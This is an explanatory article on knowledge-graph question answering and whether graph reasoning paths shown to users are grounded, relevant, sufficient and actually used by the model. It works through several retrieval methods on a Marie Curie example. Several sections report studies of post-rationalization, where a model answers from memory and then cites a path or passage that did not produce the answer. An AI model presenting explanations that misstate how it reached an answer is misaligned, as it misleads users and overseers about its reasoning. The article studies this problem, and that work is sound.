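# Knowledge graph reasoning paths as explanations for language model answers

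## Knowledge graphs, reasoning paths and what a path can show

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Each node stands for an entity, such as a person, place or event, and each edge stands for a relation between two entities. The basic unit is the triple, which records one fact as a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as described in the survey *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026). In recent years researchers have used these graphs to supply facts to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these systems also show the user a chain of triples as the reason for the answer.

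Six triples about the family of the physicist Marie Curie are enough to introduce the vocabulary:

- Marie Curie → spouse → Pierre Curie
- Marie Curie → child → Irène Joliot-Curie
- Marie Curie → place of birth → Warsaw
- Irène Joliot-Curie → father → Pierre Curie
- Irène Joliot-Curie → place of birth → Paris
- Pierre Curie → place of birth → Paris

A hop is a move along one triple, from head to tail. Finding the birthplace of Marie Curie's husband takes two hops, one from her node to Pierre Curie and another from him to Paris. The sequence of relations alone, "spouse, then place of birth", is a relation path. It contains no entities, so in a larger graph it could be used for any married person. Adding the entities gives a reasoning path: Marie Curie → spouse → Pierre Curie → place of birth → Paris.

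*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a graph G as a set of triples (e, r, e′), a relation path z as a sequence of relations r₁, …, r_l, and a reasoning path as an instance of z in G that runs from an entity e₀ to an entity e_l. A reasoning path can be checked because each step (e_{i−1}, r_i, e_i) must be a triple in G, a condition stated in *Explore-on-Graph* (2026). One relation path can have many instances. In an example from *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), the single relation from the Best Actor Oscar to its winners leads to 97 actors, and every further hop starts from all of them. A question's path set is all the reasoning paths that a system gives to the model, or shows to the reader, for that question.

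### Answering questions from a graph

In knowledge graph question answering, a system receives a graph and a question in ordinary language, and has to return the entities in the graph that answer the question. Researchers usually assume that the names in the question have already been matched to nodes. One family of methods translates the question into a formal database query and runs it, which gives exact results when the query is right but often returns nothing when it is malformed. The other family retrieves triples or paths and puts them in the prompt of a language model, which answers in words.

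The second approach is a form of retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the term for models that combine two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is the information stored in a model's numerical weights during training. The other is an external store that people can inspect, correct or replace without retraining the model.

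Most of the facts in this research come from two public graphs, Freebase and Wikidata. The company Metaweb opened Freebase, a collaborative database, in 2007. Google bought Metaweb in 2010 and shut Freebase down in 2016, but researchers still use copies, which Luo and colleagues put at about 88 million entities, 20 thousand relations and 126 million triples. Some entities have no readable name in the data. The actor Adrien Brody, for example, can appear only as the code m.0f4vbz, and a reader learns very little from a path through such a node. Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation has hosted since 2012, is Freebase's successor. Volunteers still edit it, and it held about 1.65 billion statements in early 2025.

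Both standard benchmarks draw on Freebase. WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), from 2016, has 1,628 test questions. About two thirds of these need one hop, and the rest need two. Nearly half the WebQSP questions have more than one correct answer. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), from 2018, has 3,531 test questions that need up to four hops, and about a fifth of them need three or more.

Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the system's first answer is correct. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a question has four correct answers and a system gives three answers, two of them correct, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is about 0.57.

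All of these measures assess only the answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang object that a system can score well on them by recalling the answer from parametric memory, and results from Luo and colleagues show how often this could happen. Without a graph, the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT had a Hits@1 of 66.8% on WebQSP and 39.9% on CWQ. Adding retrieved paths to the prompt raised these scores to 81.5% and 52.7%. The WebQSP scores imply that the model answered at least 48% of the questions correctly both with and without paths. That is more than half of the questions it answered correctly with paths.

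### Four properties of a path offered as an explanation

Three paths in the Curie graph lead from Marie Curie to Paris, and a system asked for the birthplace of her husband might show any of them:

- the marriage path: Marie Curie → spouse → Pierre Curie → place of birth → Paris
- the daughter path: Marie Curie → child → Irène Joliot-Curie → place of birth → Paris
- the co-parent path: Marie Curie → child → Irène Joliot-Curie → father → Pierre Curie → place of birth → Paris

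Each of the three is *grounded*, meaning that every step is a triple in the graph. Much of the property's appeal is that a program can check it by looking up each triple, without understanding the question. A grounded path can still be factually wrong, because the graph itself may contain errors. If the graph had the wrong birthplace for Pierre Curie, a path that used that triple would still be grounded.

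A path is *relevant* if it bears on what the question asks. The daughter path is not relevant, because it gives the birthplace of a different family member. It reaches the right city only because father and daughter happened to come from the same one. In a family where they came from different cities, the same relations would lead to a wrong answer. A *spurious path* is a grounded path that ends at a correct answer without expressing what the question asks.

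*Sufficiency* asks for more. A path is sufficient if a reader who accepts every triple in it, and knows nothing else about the matter, can conclude the answer. The co-parent path picks out the right man and the right city, yet it establishes only that the father of Marie Curie's child came from Paris. No triple in it records a marriage. (One could also call this path spurious, since "child, then father" is not what "husband" means. The line between a weakly relevant path and an insufficient one is to some extent a matter of judgement.)

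Gaps of this sort also appear in the examples that papers use to present their methods. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) describes a method that lets a model write only paths that exist in the graph. One of its successful examples answers a question about the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson with a path from Ferguson to his child Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but having a child together does not show that two people are married. Luo and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented example in which the path to Alice's child goes from Alice to Bob, whom she married, and then to Charlie, whose father is Bob, but Charlie could be Bob's son by someone else.

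This is especially likely when a question carries an extra condition. Liu, Zhou and Wang discuss a request for American directors who have worked with a winner of the Best Actor Oscar. A path from the award to a winner and then to a director reaches Tom Hooper, who is British. Without another triple giving the director's nationality, the path only supports him as a candidate. They say that earlier methods in which the model explores the graph step by step left the nationality check to the model's parametric memory.

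The last property is *dependence*, which means that the model's answer depended on the path. Suppose a system retrieves the marriage path, puts it in the prompt, and the model answers "Paris". The path is grounded, relevant and sufficient, but the model may have already known Pierre Curie's birthplace from training. It might have written "Paris" with no path in the prompt, or even with a path whose last triple named Lyon. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) raised this concern early, noting that a model given the relevant facts may still base its answer on its weights. The printed path and answer look the same whether or not the model used the path.

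Dependence matters to a reader who wants to know whether the model will follow the graph after an editor corrects it, or why it failed on some other question. A reader who only wants to check that the answer is Paris doesn't need it, because a grounded and sufficient path is good evidence for Paris whatever happened inside the model. Dependence also doesn't guarantee the other properties. For example, a model might read the daughter path and copy its last entity, in which case the path would accurately show how the model got its answer but would be a bad argument for that answer.

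Research on citations makes a similar distinction. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a faithful citation by a model that retrieves documents: the system must have retrieved the cited document, the document must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. They observe that earlier evaluations focused on support and largely ignored the causal condition.

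### Two senses of "faithful"

In writing on knowledge graphs and language models, "faithful" often means "grounded". Luo and colleagues call a relation path a faithful plan when it is grounded in the graph. Their formal definition accepts any relation path with at least one instance in the graph that joins an entity in the question to an answer, and they take their training examples from the shortest such paths. By that standard, the marriage path and the daughter path, both two hops long, are equally faithful plans for finding the birthplace of Marie Curie's husband. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* likewise counts reasoning as faithful when the path the model wrote can be found in the graph, and reports a score of 100% on both WebQSP and CWQ under that definition.

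Interpretability research, which studies how to explain the behaviour of trained models, uses "faithful" differently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The warning also applies to graph paths, because a readable chain of real facts is likely to be very plausible.

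Both uses of "faithful" are acceptable. Older work on text generation called an output faithful if the input supported it, and graph researchers use the word in a similar sense. Problems arise when a reader mistakes a result in one sense for a result in the other, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's reasoning. From here on, a "faithful explanation" is one that reports what the model's answer depended on, and "grounded" refers to the graph researchers' sense.

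A path can be grounded in the graph even if the model's answer does not depend on it. Anyone can check that a path is grounded by comparing it with the graph, without running the model. Whether the answer depends on the path is a question about the model's computation, which can't be settled by consulting the graph.

The 100% figure covers only questions that the system answered correctly, and it follows directly from the constraint, since the model could not write a path outside the graph. Removing the constraint hardly changed the rate of correct answers on CWQ, but the share of correct answers that came with a path that exists in the graph fell to 48.1%. For example, when asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unconstrained model wrote a path ending at Tampa but correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so the answer did not come from the path.

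With the constraint back in place, the path for the same question ends at Mobile, and so does the answer. The path is now better evidence, but we still can't tell whether the answer depends on it. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the constraint governs the words of the path, not the answers the system forms afterwards. It adds that a path must fit the intended question as well as exist in the graph. On WebQSP, removing the constraint also lowered the rate of correct answers, so the restricted search did help the system answer some questions.

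Dependence is also much harder to measure. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, and called for measuring it by degree.

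### Paths before the answer and paths after it

A system can retrieve a path for the model to read before answering, or it can search for a path that leads to an answer the model has already given. A path found afterwards may be good evidence, but it cannot have contributed to the answer, because the model did not have it when producing the answer. Wallat and colleagues make the same point about citations that a separate search adds to finished text. Such citations do not reflect how the model reached its statement, even if the model had read other documents beforehand.

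Retrieving the path first allows the answer to depend on it but doesn't ensure that it does. A model can generate an answer from parametric memory and then cite a source that seems to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and in their experiments up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may cite a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or from memory.

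Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and tighter controls. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions from five text passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentioned Ledger only because of the planted words.

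The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. A citation that moves because of four planted words is poor evidence of where an answer came from. The test shows that the model's choice of citation is sensitive to wording, but it does not prove that the model ignored the Ledger article when composing its answer.

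These experiments used text passages, and the results may differ for graph paths. But post-rationalization can happen whenever a model already knows the answer and the source mentions it. The set of paths for the Curie question would contain "Paris" several times.

Taking the path from inside the model does not remove the problem either. In *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, Zhai and Zubiaga (2023) examined systems that join a language model to a graph neural network, a second network that processes the graph. Researchers had been explaining these systems' answers by citing the graph connections to which the second network gave the most weight. Zhai and Zubiaga argue that this network often has little influence on the prediction, because the language model makes up for its weaknesses. They point to earlier work in which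 a program that only counted the types of connections in the graph did about as well as the elaborate networks. By Jacovi and Goldberg's advice, the claim that such a system is interpretable by design needs the same testing as any explanation added afterwards.

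## How candidate paths are found

A graph the size of Freebase contains far more paths than a model could read, so every system must pick a few candidates. The methods differ mainly in when they use the graph: after the model has planned a route, at every hop, as the model writes each word, or only after the model has proposed an answer. The question about the birthplace of Marie Curie's husband is small enough to work through by hand with all four methods, using the six triples of the Curie graph. The probabilities and scores in the worked examples are illustrative.

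### Planning a route and then filling it in

In Reasoning on Graphs, a 2023 method by Luo and colleagues, a language model first reads the question and writes a few relation paths that might lead to the answer, without consulting the graph. A program then finds the entities in the graph that fit those paths.

An ordinary model is poorly prepared for the first step because it hasn't learned which relations a particular graph contains. It might output "husband" where the graph only has "spouse". Luo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on questions from WebQSP and CWQ, using the shortest paths between question and answer as the target plans.

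The trained model writes its plans by beam search, which extends several unfinished sequences in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones. Suppose the model gives "spouse" a probability of 0.7 as the first relation, "child" 0.2 and "place of birth" 0.1. A beam of three keeps all of them. If "place of birth" has a probability of 0.8 after "spouse", the plan "spouse, then place of birth" scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. "Child, then place of birth" might score 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and "spouse, then place of death" 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If every other plan scores lower, the model outputs these three.

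The program then runs a constrained breadth-first search. It starts at Marie Curie and follows only triples whose relation comes next in the plan. For the first plan, it follows "spouse" to Pierre Curie and then "place of birth" to Paris, which gives the marriage path. The second plan gives the daughter path. The third reaches Pierre Curie but returns nothing, since the graph has no place of death for him. The two completed paths go into a prompt, and the same trained model writes an answer from them.

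Luo and colleagues write the procedure as

P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q)

where q is the question, a the answer, G the graph and z a plan. P(z | q) is the probability that the model writes the plan, and P(a | q, z, G) is the probability that it reaches the answer from whatever the graph returns for that plan. In practice three plans stand in for the sum over all possible ones. The graph doesn't appear in P(z | q), so planning depends only on the question and on what the model learned in training. This has a practical advantage. Relations change less often than facts do, and if an editor corrects Pierre Curie's birthplace, the old plan will retrieve the new city without any retraining.

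Every path the search returns is grounded, because the program assembles it from triples. The search also returns every instance of a plan, which can be more than the question needs. One of Luo and colleagues' test questions asks for the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. A sensible plan leads through the St. Louis Cardinals to both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, the team's spring training ground in Florida, so the answering model has to determine which one is the home stadium.

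Whether the plan suits the question is up to the model, and this matters a good deal. When Luo and colleagues replaced the planned paths with random ones from the graph, F1 on WebQSP fell from 70.8% to 35.2%. That was worse than the 49.7% their model scored with no paths at all, even though the random paths were just as grounded as the planned ones. (On CWQ, random paths did slightly better than none.)

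The result also depends on how the starting node is chosen. Another of their examples asks what type of government is used in "the country with Northern District". ChatGPT replied that it needed to know which country was meant, while Reasoning on Graphs went from Northern District to Israel and on to "parliamentary system". Reasoning on Graphs received the question with its entity already matched to a node in Freebase, whereas ChatGPT received only the text. Several places have a Northern District, so ChatGPT's request for more detail was reasonable, although Luo and colleagues present it as a gap in ChatGPT's knowledge.

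### Searching one hop at a time

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses models with no special training and lets them look at the graph before every move. The model chooses each relation from a list, so it never has to guess what the relation is called.

For the Curie question with a beam of two, the model first picks Marie Curie as the starting entity. A program lists the relations at her node, which are "spouse", "child" and "place of birth", and the model scores their relevance to the question. If the scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, "spouse" and "child" stay in the beam. The program then looks up the entities they lead to, Pierre Curie and Irène Joliot-Curie. Each relation leads to only one person here, but when a relation leads to many entities, the model scores those too and keeps the best. The model then judges whether the two one-hop paths are enough to answer the question,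 and it should find that they are not.

The second round starts from both Pierre Curie and Irène. The program lists relations in both directions, so the list for Pierre includes his place of birth and the "father" link from Irène's node to his. Suppose the model selects "place of birth" for both people. Both relations lead to Paris, the model classifies the evidence as sufficient, and it answers using the marriage path and the daughter path.

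With a beam of width N and a limit of D hops, this takes at most 2ND + D + 1 calls to the model. Each hop needs up to N calls to choose relations, N to choose entities and one to decide whether to stop, and a final call produces the answer. Sun and colleagues set both N and D to three, which gives a maximum of 22 calls. On WebQSP, *Graph-constrained Reasoning* reports an average of 11.6 calls and 16 seconds per question for this method, compared with two calls and 2.6 seconds for Reasoning on Graphs. Sun and colleagues also describe a variant that makes fewer calls by choosing entities at random. They reason that entities reached by the same relation tend to be of the same kind, so the choice has little effect on which relations are available at the next hop. The variant also works better on nodes that have no readable name, since the model doesn't have to score them.

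Every triple on an explored path comes from a database query, so these paths are grounded as well. However, the scoring can discard the right path. If the model drops "spouse" in the first round, it can no longer find the marriage path. It could still get from Irène to her father and on to Paris with a third hop, but that is the co-parent path, which doesn't include a marriage.

The model can stop searching too early or too late. A model that remembers where Pierre Curie came from may stop after one hop, so that the path ends at Pierre while the answer is Paris. Sun and colleagues treat this mixing of graph facts and model memory as a strength. In their opening example, a search starting from Canberra has to find Australia's majority party, but the graph lacks that relation. The search finds the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the model supplies his party from parametric memory. The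 answer is correct, but a reader checking the path will find no triple in the graph for the last step.

Stopping too late can also spoil an answer. Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *FiDeLiS*, ran Think-on-Graph on a question about the form of government in the country that uses the Iranian rial. The search went from the currency to Iran and then to "Islamic republic", which was a correct answer, but it continued back to Iran, and the system answered "Iran". In Sui and colleagues' own method, the model turns the question into a statement and judges whether that statement follows from the path, which is a narrower test than whether the evidence is sufficient. On WebQSP their paths averaged 2.4 steps, close to the 2.3 of the reference paths, while those of Think-on-Graph averaged 3.1. On CWQ their paths stopped somewhat early, averaging 2.8 steps against 3.2 for the reference paths.

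If Think-on-Graph reaches the depth limit and the model still finds the evidence insufficient, the model answers using only what it learned in training. Displaying the explored paths beside that answer would be misleading, because the model had just judged that they were not enough to support an answer.

Two methods from 2024, both abbreviated PoG, change how the search proceeds. In Plan-on-Graph, by Chen, Tong and colleagues, the model first breaks the question into smaller objectives, such as finding the husband and then finding his birthplace. It can keep a different number of candidates at each hop. It can also return to an entity it had left behind, so after starting with "child", it could go back to Marie Curie and try "spouse". This lets the model recover from an early mistake if it notices it. In *KnowPath*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 16.3 model calls per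 CWQ question for Plan-on-Graph and 22.6 for Think-on-Graph. The second figure is slightly above the maximum of 22 from Sun and colleagues' formula, so the two groups probably counted calls differently.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Paths-over-Graph* that a model judging one hop at a time can discard the right path before its value is clear. Their method instead retrieves whole paths before asking the model to choose among them. The model first predicts how far the answer is from each entity in the question. A program then collects paths that pass through all of those entities, searching from both ends toward the middle.

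The predicted distance D sets the length of the paths. If the question names k entities, the first search looks for paths longer than k(D − 1) hops and no longer than kD. The question about Marie Curie's husband names one entity and has a predicted distance of two, so only two-hop paths qualify. If the model rates these paths as insufficient, D rises to three and the co-parent path becomes a candidate.

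The method's advantage is clearer when a question names two entities, such as "Which of Marie Curie's children came from Paris?" The answer should lie one hop from Marie Curie and one hop from Paris, so the program looks for paths of at most two hops that join them. This search excludes Warsaw but finds two paths, one through Irène and one through Pierre Curie, who was not her child. Requiring a path to contain every entity in the question removes many irrelevant candidates, but the model still has to read the relations to choose among the rest.

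If this first phase fails, a second phase has the model predict possible answers from memory, and the program looks for paths that pass through both these answers and the question's entities. If that also fails, a third phase extends the existing paths to neighbouring nodes. After each phase, the model checks again whether it has enough information to answer. If the third phase fails too, the model answers from the paths and its own knowledge together.

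### Writing a path that the graph allows

Reasoning on Graphs lets the model plan paths that don't exist in the graph. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* presents this as a serious weakness, stating that the earlier method "still experiences 33% hallucination errors". The figure comes from Sui and colleagues, who examined what Reasoning on Graphs generated for WebQSP and found that 67% was valid, 18% had formatting errors, and 15% used relations that were not in the graph.

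So more than half of the 33% is badly formatted output, which is a different problem from inventing facts. It is also unclear whether the 33% refers to steps or paths, because Sui and colleagues define their measure as a share of steps but then describe 33% of paths as invalid. If a third of all steps were invalid and the errors were independent, about 55% of two-step paths, not 33%, would contain at least one invalid step (1 − 0.67²).

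The errors also seem to be in the plans before the program fills them in. A plan with a nonexistent relation retrieves nothing, so the system can miss an answer, but retrieval won't turn the plan into a false path. The 33% should therefore not be read as the share of displayed paths that are false.

Graph-constrained reasoning prevents a language model from writing paths that don't exist in the graph. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method sets that probability to zero for any token that would take the path outside the graph.

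To do this quickly, a program first collects every path within two hops of the entities in the question and stores them in a prefix tree. This is a structure in which sequences that begin in the same way share a branch until they diverge. For the Curie question, with each name treated as one token, the tree looks like this:

```
Marie Curie
├── spouse
│   └── Pierre Curie *
│       └── place of birth
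│           └── Paris *
├── child
│   └── Irène Joliot-Curie *
│       ├── father
│       │   └── Pierre Curie *
│       └── place of birth
│           └── Paris *
└── place of birth
    └── Warsaw *
```

An asterisk marks a point where a path may end, so the tree holds six paths, three of one hop and three of two. Suppose the model has written "Marie Curie" and would give "husband" a probability of 0.5, "spouse" 0.3 and "child" 0.1. The tree has no branch for "husband", so its probability drops to zero and "spouse" becomes the most likely continuation. After "spouse" the only possible token is "Pierre Curie". The model may then end the path or continue with "place of birth". If it continues, it must then write "Paris", even if "Lyon" would otherwise have been more likely.

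When the model finishes the path, the constraint switches off and the model writes a provisional answer. The method uses beam search to produce ten paths, each with a provisional answer, and passes them to a second, general-purpose model, which writes the final answer. The researchers used ChatGPT and GPT-4o-mini for this step.

The formula for the first model's output shows what the tree contributes:

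P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) · ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | q, w₁…wᵢ₋₁) · C(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

Here w is the path and wᵢ is its i-th token. C is the constraint, which equals 1 if the tokens so far match the beginning of a stored path and 0 if they don't.

The constraint C depends on the question q only through the entity where the tree starts, so the tree is the same for any question about Marie Curie. C assigns a value of 1 to every token of the marriage path, the daughter path, and the path to Warsaw. A beam of ten has room for all six paths in the tree. The constraint therefore ensures that the paths are grounded in the graph, but their relevance to the question depends entirely on the probabilities the model assigns.

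*Graph-constrained Reasoning* shows how much depends on those probabilities by applying the same constraint to different path-writing models and letting ChatGPT write the final answers. With an untrained Llama 3.1 of eight billion parameters, the output contained a correct answer for 28% of the questions. Training the same model on graph paths raised this to 93%. Since the constraint applied both times, training mostly improved the choice among grounded paths. The untrained version also fell well below the 59% that ChatGPT reached on WebQSP with no graph at all, which suggests that grounded but unhelpful paths can make answers worse. Training mattered more than size, as a trained model with half a billion parameters reached 87%, compared with 39% for an untrained model with 70 billion.

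The two-hop limit also excludes some paths. The co-parent path has three hops, so it isn't in the tree and the model cannot write it. Leaving it out does no harm for this question, but the full path may also be missing for the CWQ questions that need three hops or more. Sometimes two shorter paths from different entities can together cover the full path. Raising the limit takes much more computation because the number of paths multiplies with every hop. If each node had 100 triples, two hops would give 10,000 paths and three would give a million.

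### Proposing an answer and then looking for a path

*BYOKG-RAG* (Mavromatis, Adeshina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for organisations that bring their own knowledge graph. Such a graph usually comes without the thousands of example questions needed to train a path-writing model. The system therefore combines several search methods, so that one may succeed where another fails.

In a single call, a language model that has not been fine-tuned for the task reads the question and a description of the graph's relations, then writes the entities in the question, some relation paths, a formal database query and one or more draft answers. A program matches the entities and draft answers to nodes with similar names. It then follows the relation paths, much as Reasoning on Graphs does, runs the query, and looks for the shortest paths between the question's entities and the draft answers.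 A separate hop-by-hop search adds more triples. All of this goes back to the model for a second round before it writes the final answer.

The second round lets the system build on what it found in the first. One test question asks when the organisation led by the sports executive Stan Kasten won the World Series. The first round connected Kasten to the Los Angeles Dodgers, and the second started from the Dodgers and found their five championships.

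The shortest-path search is unusual because its destination is an answer drafted by the model. In the first round, the model receives only the relation names from the graph, so its draft answers come from parametric memory. If it drafts "Paris" for the Curie question, the marriage path and the daughter path are equally short, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing the one that answers the question.

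A wrong draft causes more trouble. Suppose the model proposes "Warsaw", the wife's birthplace instead of the husband's. The shortest path is then Marie Curie → place of birth → Warsaw. This path is grounded and true, uses the relation the question asks about, and, at one hop, is shorter than any path to Paris. A careful reader would notice that it concerns the wrong person, but the system searched for a path to the proposed answer and found one that looks plausible.

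Two entities in a large graph often have some short connection, whether or not it answers the question. How much a path should raise confidence in a draft answer therefore depends on how much more often right drafts have one than wrong drafts do. Suppose that 95% of right drafts and 80% of wrong drafts have a short path to the question's entity. Finding a path would then raise a draft's chance of being right from 50% to only 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). The path's existence would be almost worthless as evidence, so its value would depend on what its relations mean.

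In a medical example from Mavromatis and colleagues, the question describes a woman with abdominal pain, a history of gallstones and a calcified mass near her gallbladder, and asks which diagnosis doctors should exclude first. The expected answer is gallbladder cancer. One of the retrieved paths connects abdominal aortic aneurysm to gallbladder cancer because either can cause an abdominal mass. Mavromatis and colleagues list this path among the information relevant to the correct answer, which it is, but it would support a draft answer of "aortic aneurysm" just as well.

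The system has some protection against wrong drafts. For the Curie question, the model would probably also write the relation path "spouse, then place of birth", which would put the marriage path in the prompt beside the one to Warsaw. In the second round, the model is instructed to favor answers it can derive from the retrieved material over its general knowledge. This helps when the material supports the right answer, but the material also includes the path to Warsaw. Mavromatis and colleagues report no test of what happens to wrong drafts, so we don't know how often one becomes the final answer with a path to support it.

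The search comes between a draft and a final answer, so its paths are not clearly either evidence retrieved beforehand or support added afterwards. The final answer may depend on such a path, or it may repeat the draft, in which case the path is a post-rationalization even though it was in the model's prompt. The second phase of Paths-over-Graph carries the same risk, since it also searches for paths through answers the model has predicted.

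### What later systems kept and changed

The scores and error rates above come from models that are now several generations old, such as the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would choose a bad path. The procedures are less dated, and later systems have mostly recombined them. For example, BYOKG-RAG follows planned relation paths and also searches hop by hop for the same question.

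KnowPath, also from 2025, first has the model write out complete paths from memory, such as one from Marie Curie through her husband to Paris. The model then searches the graph step by step, consulting these paths at each hop when it chooses relations and entities. Zhao and colleagues report that this cut the number of model calls on CWQ to 9.9 per question, fewer than half as many as they counted for Think-on-Graph. An accurate remembered path shortens the search, but a wrong one could steer it towards the wrong part of the graph. If the search reaches its depth limit without finding an answer, the system answers from the remembered path. That path can look just like a retrieved one even though it hasn't been checked against the graph, so a reader would need to know which kind they are seeing.

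*Reward on Path* (2026) stays closer to Reasoning on Graphs. A model still generates relation paths, a program fills them in from the graph, and a model answers from the result. The system gave a wrong or incomplete set of answers for 490 WebQSP questions (30%) and 1,616 CWQ questions (46%). To find where this sequence fails, the researchers compared the generated paths for each of these questions with a reference path taken from the benchmark's database query.

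Path generation errors, in which none of the generated paths matched the reference, made up 42.4% of the failures on WebQSP and 48.5% on CWQ. The system both missed the reference path and failed to answer fully on about 13% of all WebQSP questions and 22% of all CWQ questions. These figures may overstate how many failures the planner caused, because a path can differ from the reference and still express the question correctly.

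The paper suggests letting the stages send feedback to one another, so that a failed retrieval or a doubtful answer could prompt a new plan. This would restore some of the interaction that Think-on-Graph had and a fixed sequence lacks. Finding better paths would still leave much of the problem unsolved. In the remaining failures (57.6% on WebQSP and 51.5% on CWQ), the system had found the reference path, but the answering model still did not return all the correct answers.

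## How a path set is narrowed down

A search that finds the right path usually finds many others too. Most systems therefore score the candidates and drop the low-scoring ones before the model answers. The scoring rule determines which paths the model receives, and often which ones the user sees as the explanation.

### Three ways to score a path

*Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes PathHD, which ranks paths with arithmetic that takes little compute and calls a language model only once per question. PathHD gives every relation a fixed random vector, which is a long list of numbers. It computes a relation path's vector by multiplying the vectors of its relations in order. Reversing the order changes the result, so "founded by, then CEO of" and "CEO of, then founded by" have different vectors.

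The program also chooses a relation path as a plan for the question and computes its vector in the same way. Each candidate path z then gets the score

s(z) = sim(v_q, v_z) + α · IDF(z) − β · λ^|z|

where sim measures how closely the plan's vector v_q and the candidate's vector v_z point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for unrelated ones. IDF(z) is a bonus for relation paths that rarely appear among the candidates for the training questions, and the last term adjusts for the path's length |z|. The constants α, β and λ control the size of these two optional adjustments.

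Since the vectors are random, "spouse" is no closer to "married to" than to "place of birth". The similarity therefore shows whether a candidate has the planned relations in the planned order, and a poor plan leads to a poor ranking.

PathHD sends the three highest-scoring paths to the model, which returns an answer, the numbers of the paths that support it, and a short rationale. For a test question about which films star Logan Lerman and were edited by Mary Jo Markey, the editing relation scored highest (0.2548), followed by a path from a person's nationality to a film's country (0.2527) and the path from an actor to his films (0.2505). The model combined the first and third paths and correctly answered *The Perks of Being a Wallflower*. If PathHD had kept only two paths, the model would have received the irrelevant nationality path but not the actor path.

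The number of paths kept had little effect on accuracy on average. With three paths, Hits@1 was 86.2% on WebQSP and 71.5% on CWQ. When Liu and colleagues gave the model every candidate path, the scores were 85.8% and 70.7%, and each question took about half a second longer. Keeping fewer paths therefore made the system faster without lowering its scores, but the small gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the discarded paths had been misleading the model.

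The scoring rule in *S-Path-RAG*, by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), resembles route planning on a map where some roads cost more than others. An edge e, which joins entities u and v by relation r, has the cost

w_e = α · c(e) + β · (1 − sim(u, v)) + γ · π(r)

and a path p has the following score for question q:

score(p; q) = −Σ w_e + λ · sem(p, q)

Here c(e) is a structural cost, sim(u, v) is the similarity of the two entities, and π(r) is a value attached to the relation type. The sum runs over all edges in the path. The last term, sem(p, q), measures how well the whole path matches the question, and the other Greek letters are weights.

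Suppose the total edge cost in the Curie graph is 0.8 for the marriage path and 0.7 for the daughter path, so the daughter path ranks higher on cost alone. If λ is 1 and the match with the question is 0.9 for the marriage path and 0.3 for the daughter path, their scores are 0.1 and −0.4, and the marriage path ranks higher. The edge costs as written don't depend on the question, so the match term has to distinguish a relevant path from one that is merely short.

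The search collects between 50 and 200 candidate paths. A neural network then scores them again, and a second network, the verifier, estimates how useful each path is for answering the question. The verifier's training examples include bad paths that a language model rated plausible, which are likely to fool human readers too. When Fu and colleagues removed the verifier, F1 fell from 78.2% to 74.1% on WebQSP and from 75.2% to 70.7% on CWQ.

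Their retrieval figures need more caution. They report that the system found a reference path for the same share of questions, 95.7%, on both benchmarks, even though CWQ is much harder. The same comparison includes a retrieval figure for ChatGPT without a graph, although that setup retrieves no paths.

S-Path-RAG also differs from PathHD in how it passes the chosen paths to the model. It turns each path into a vector and feeds a weighted mixture of these vectors into the model's internal layers. The answers depend on this mixture, since F1 fell by 21.4% when Fu and colleagues set it to zero. But the written paths and weights that a user sees are a translation of the vectors the model received.

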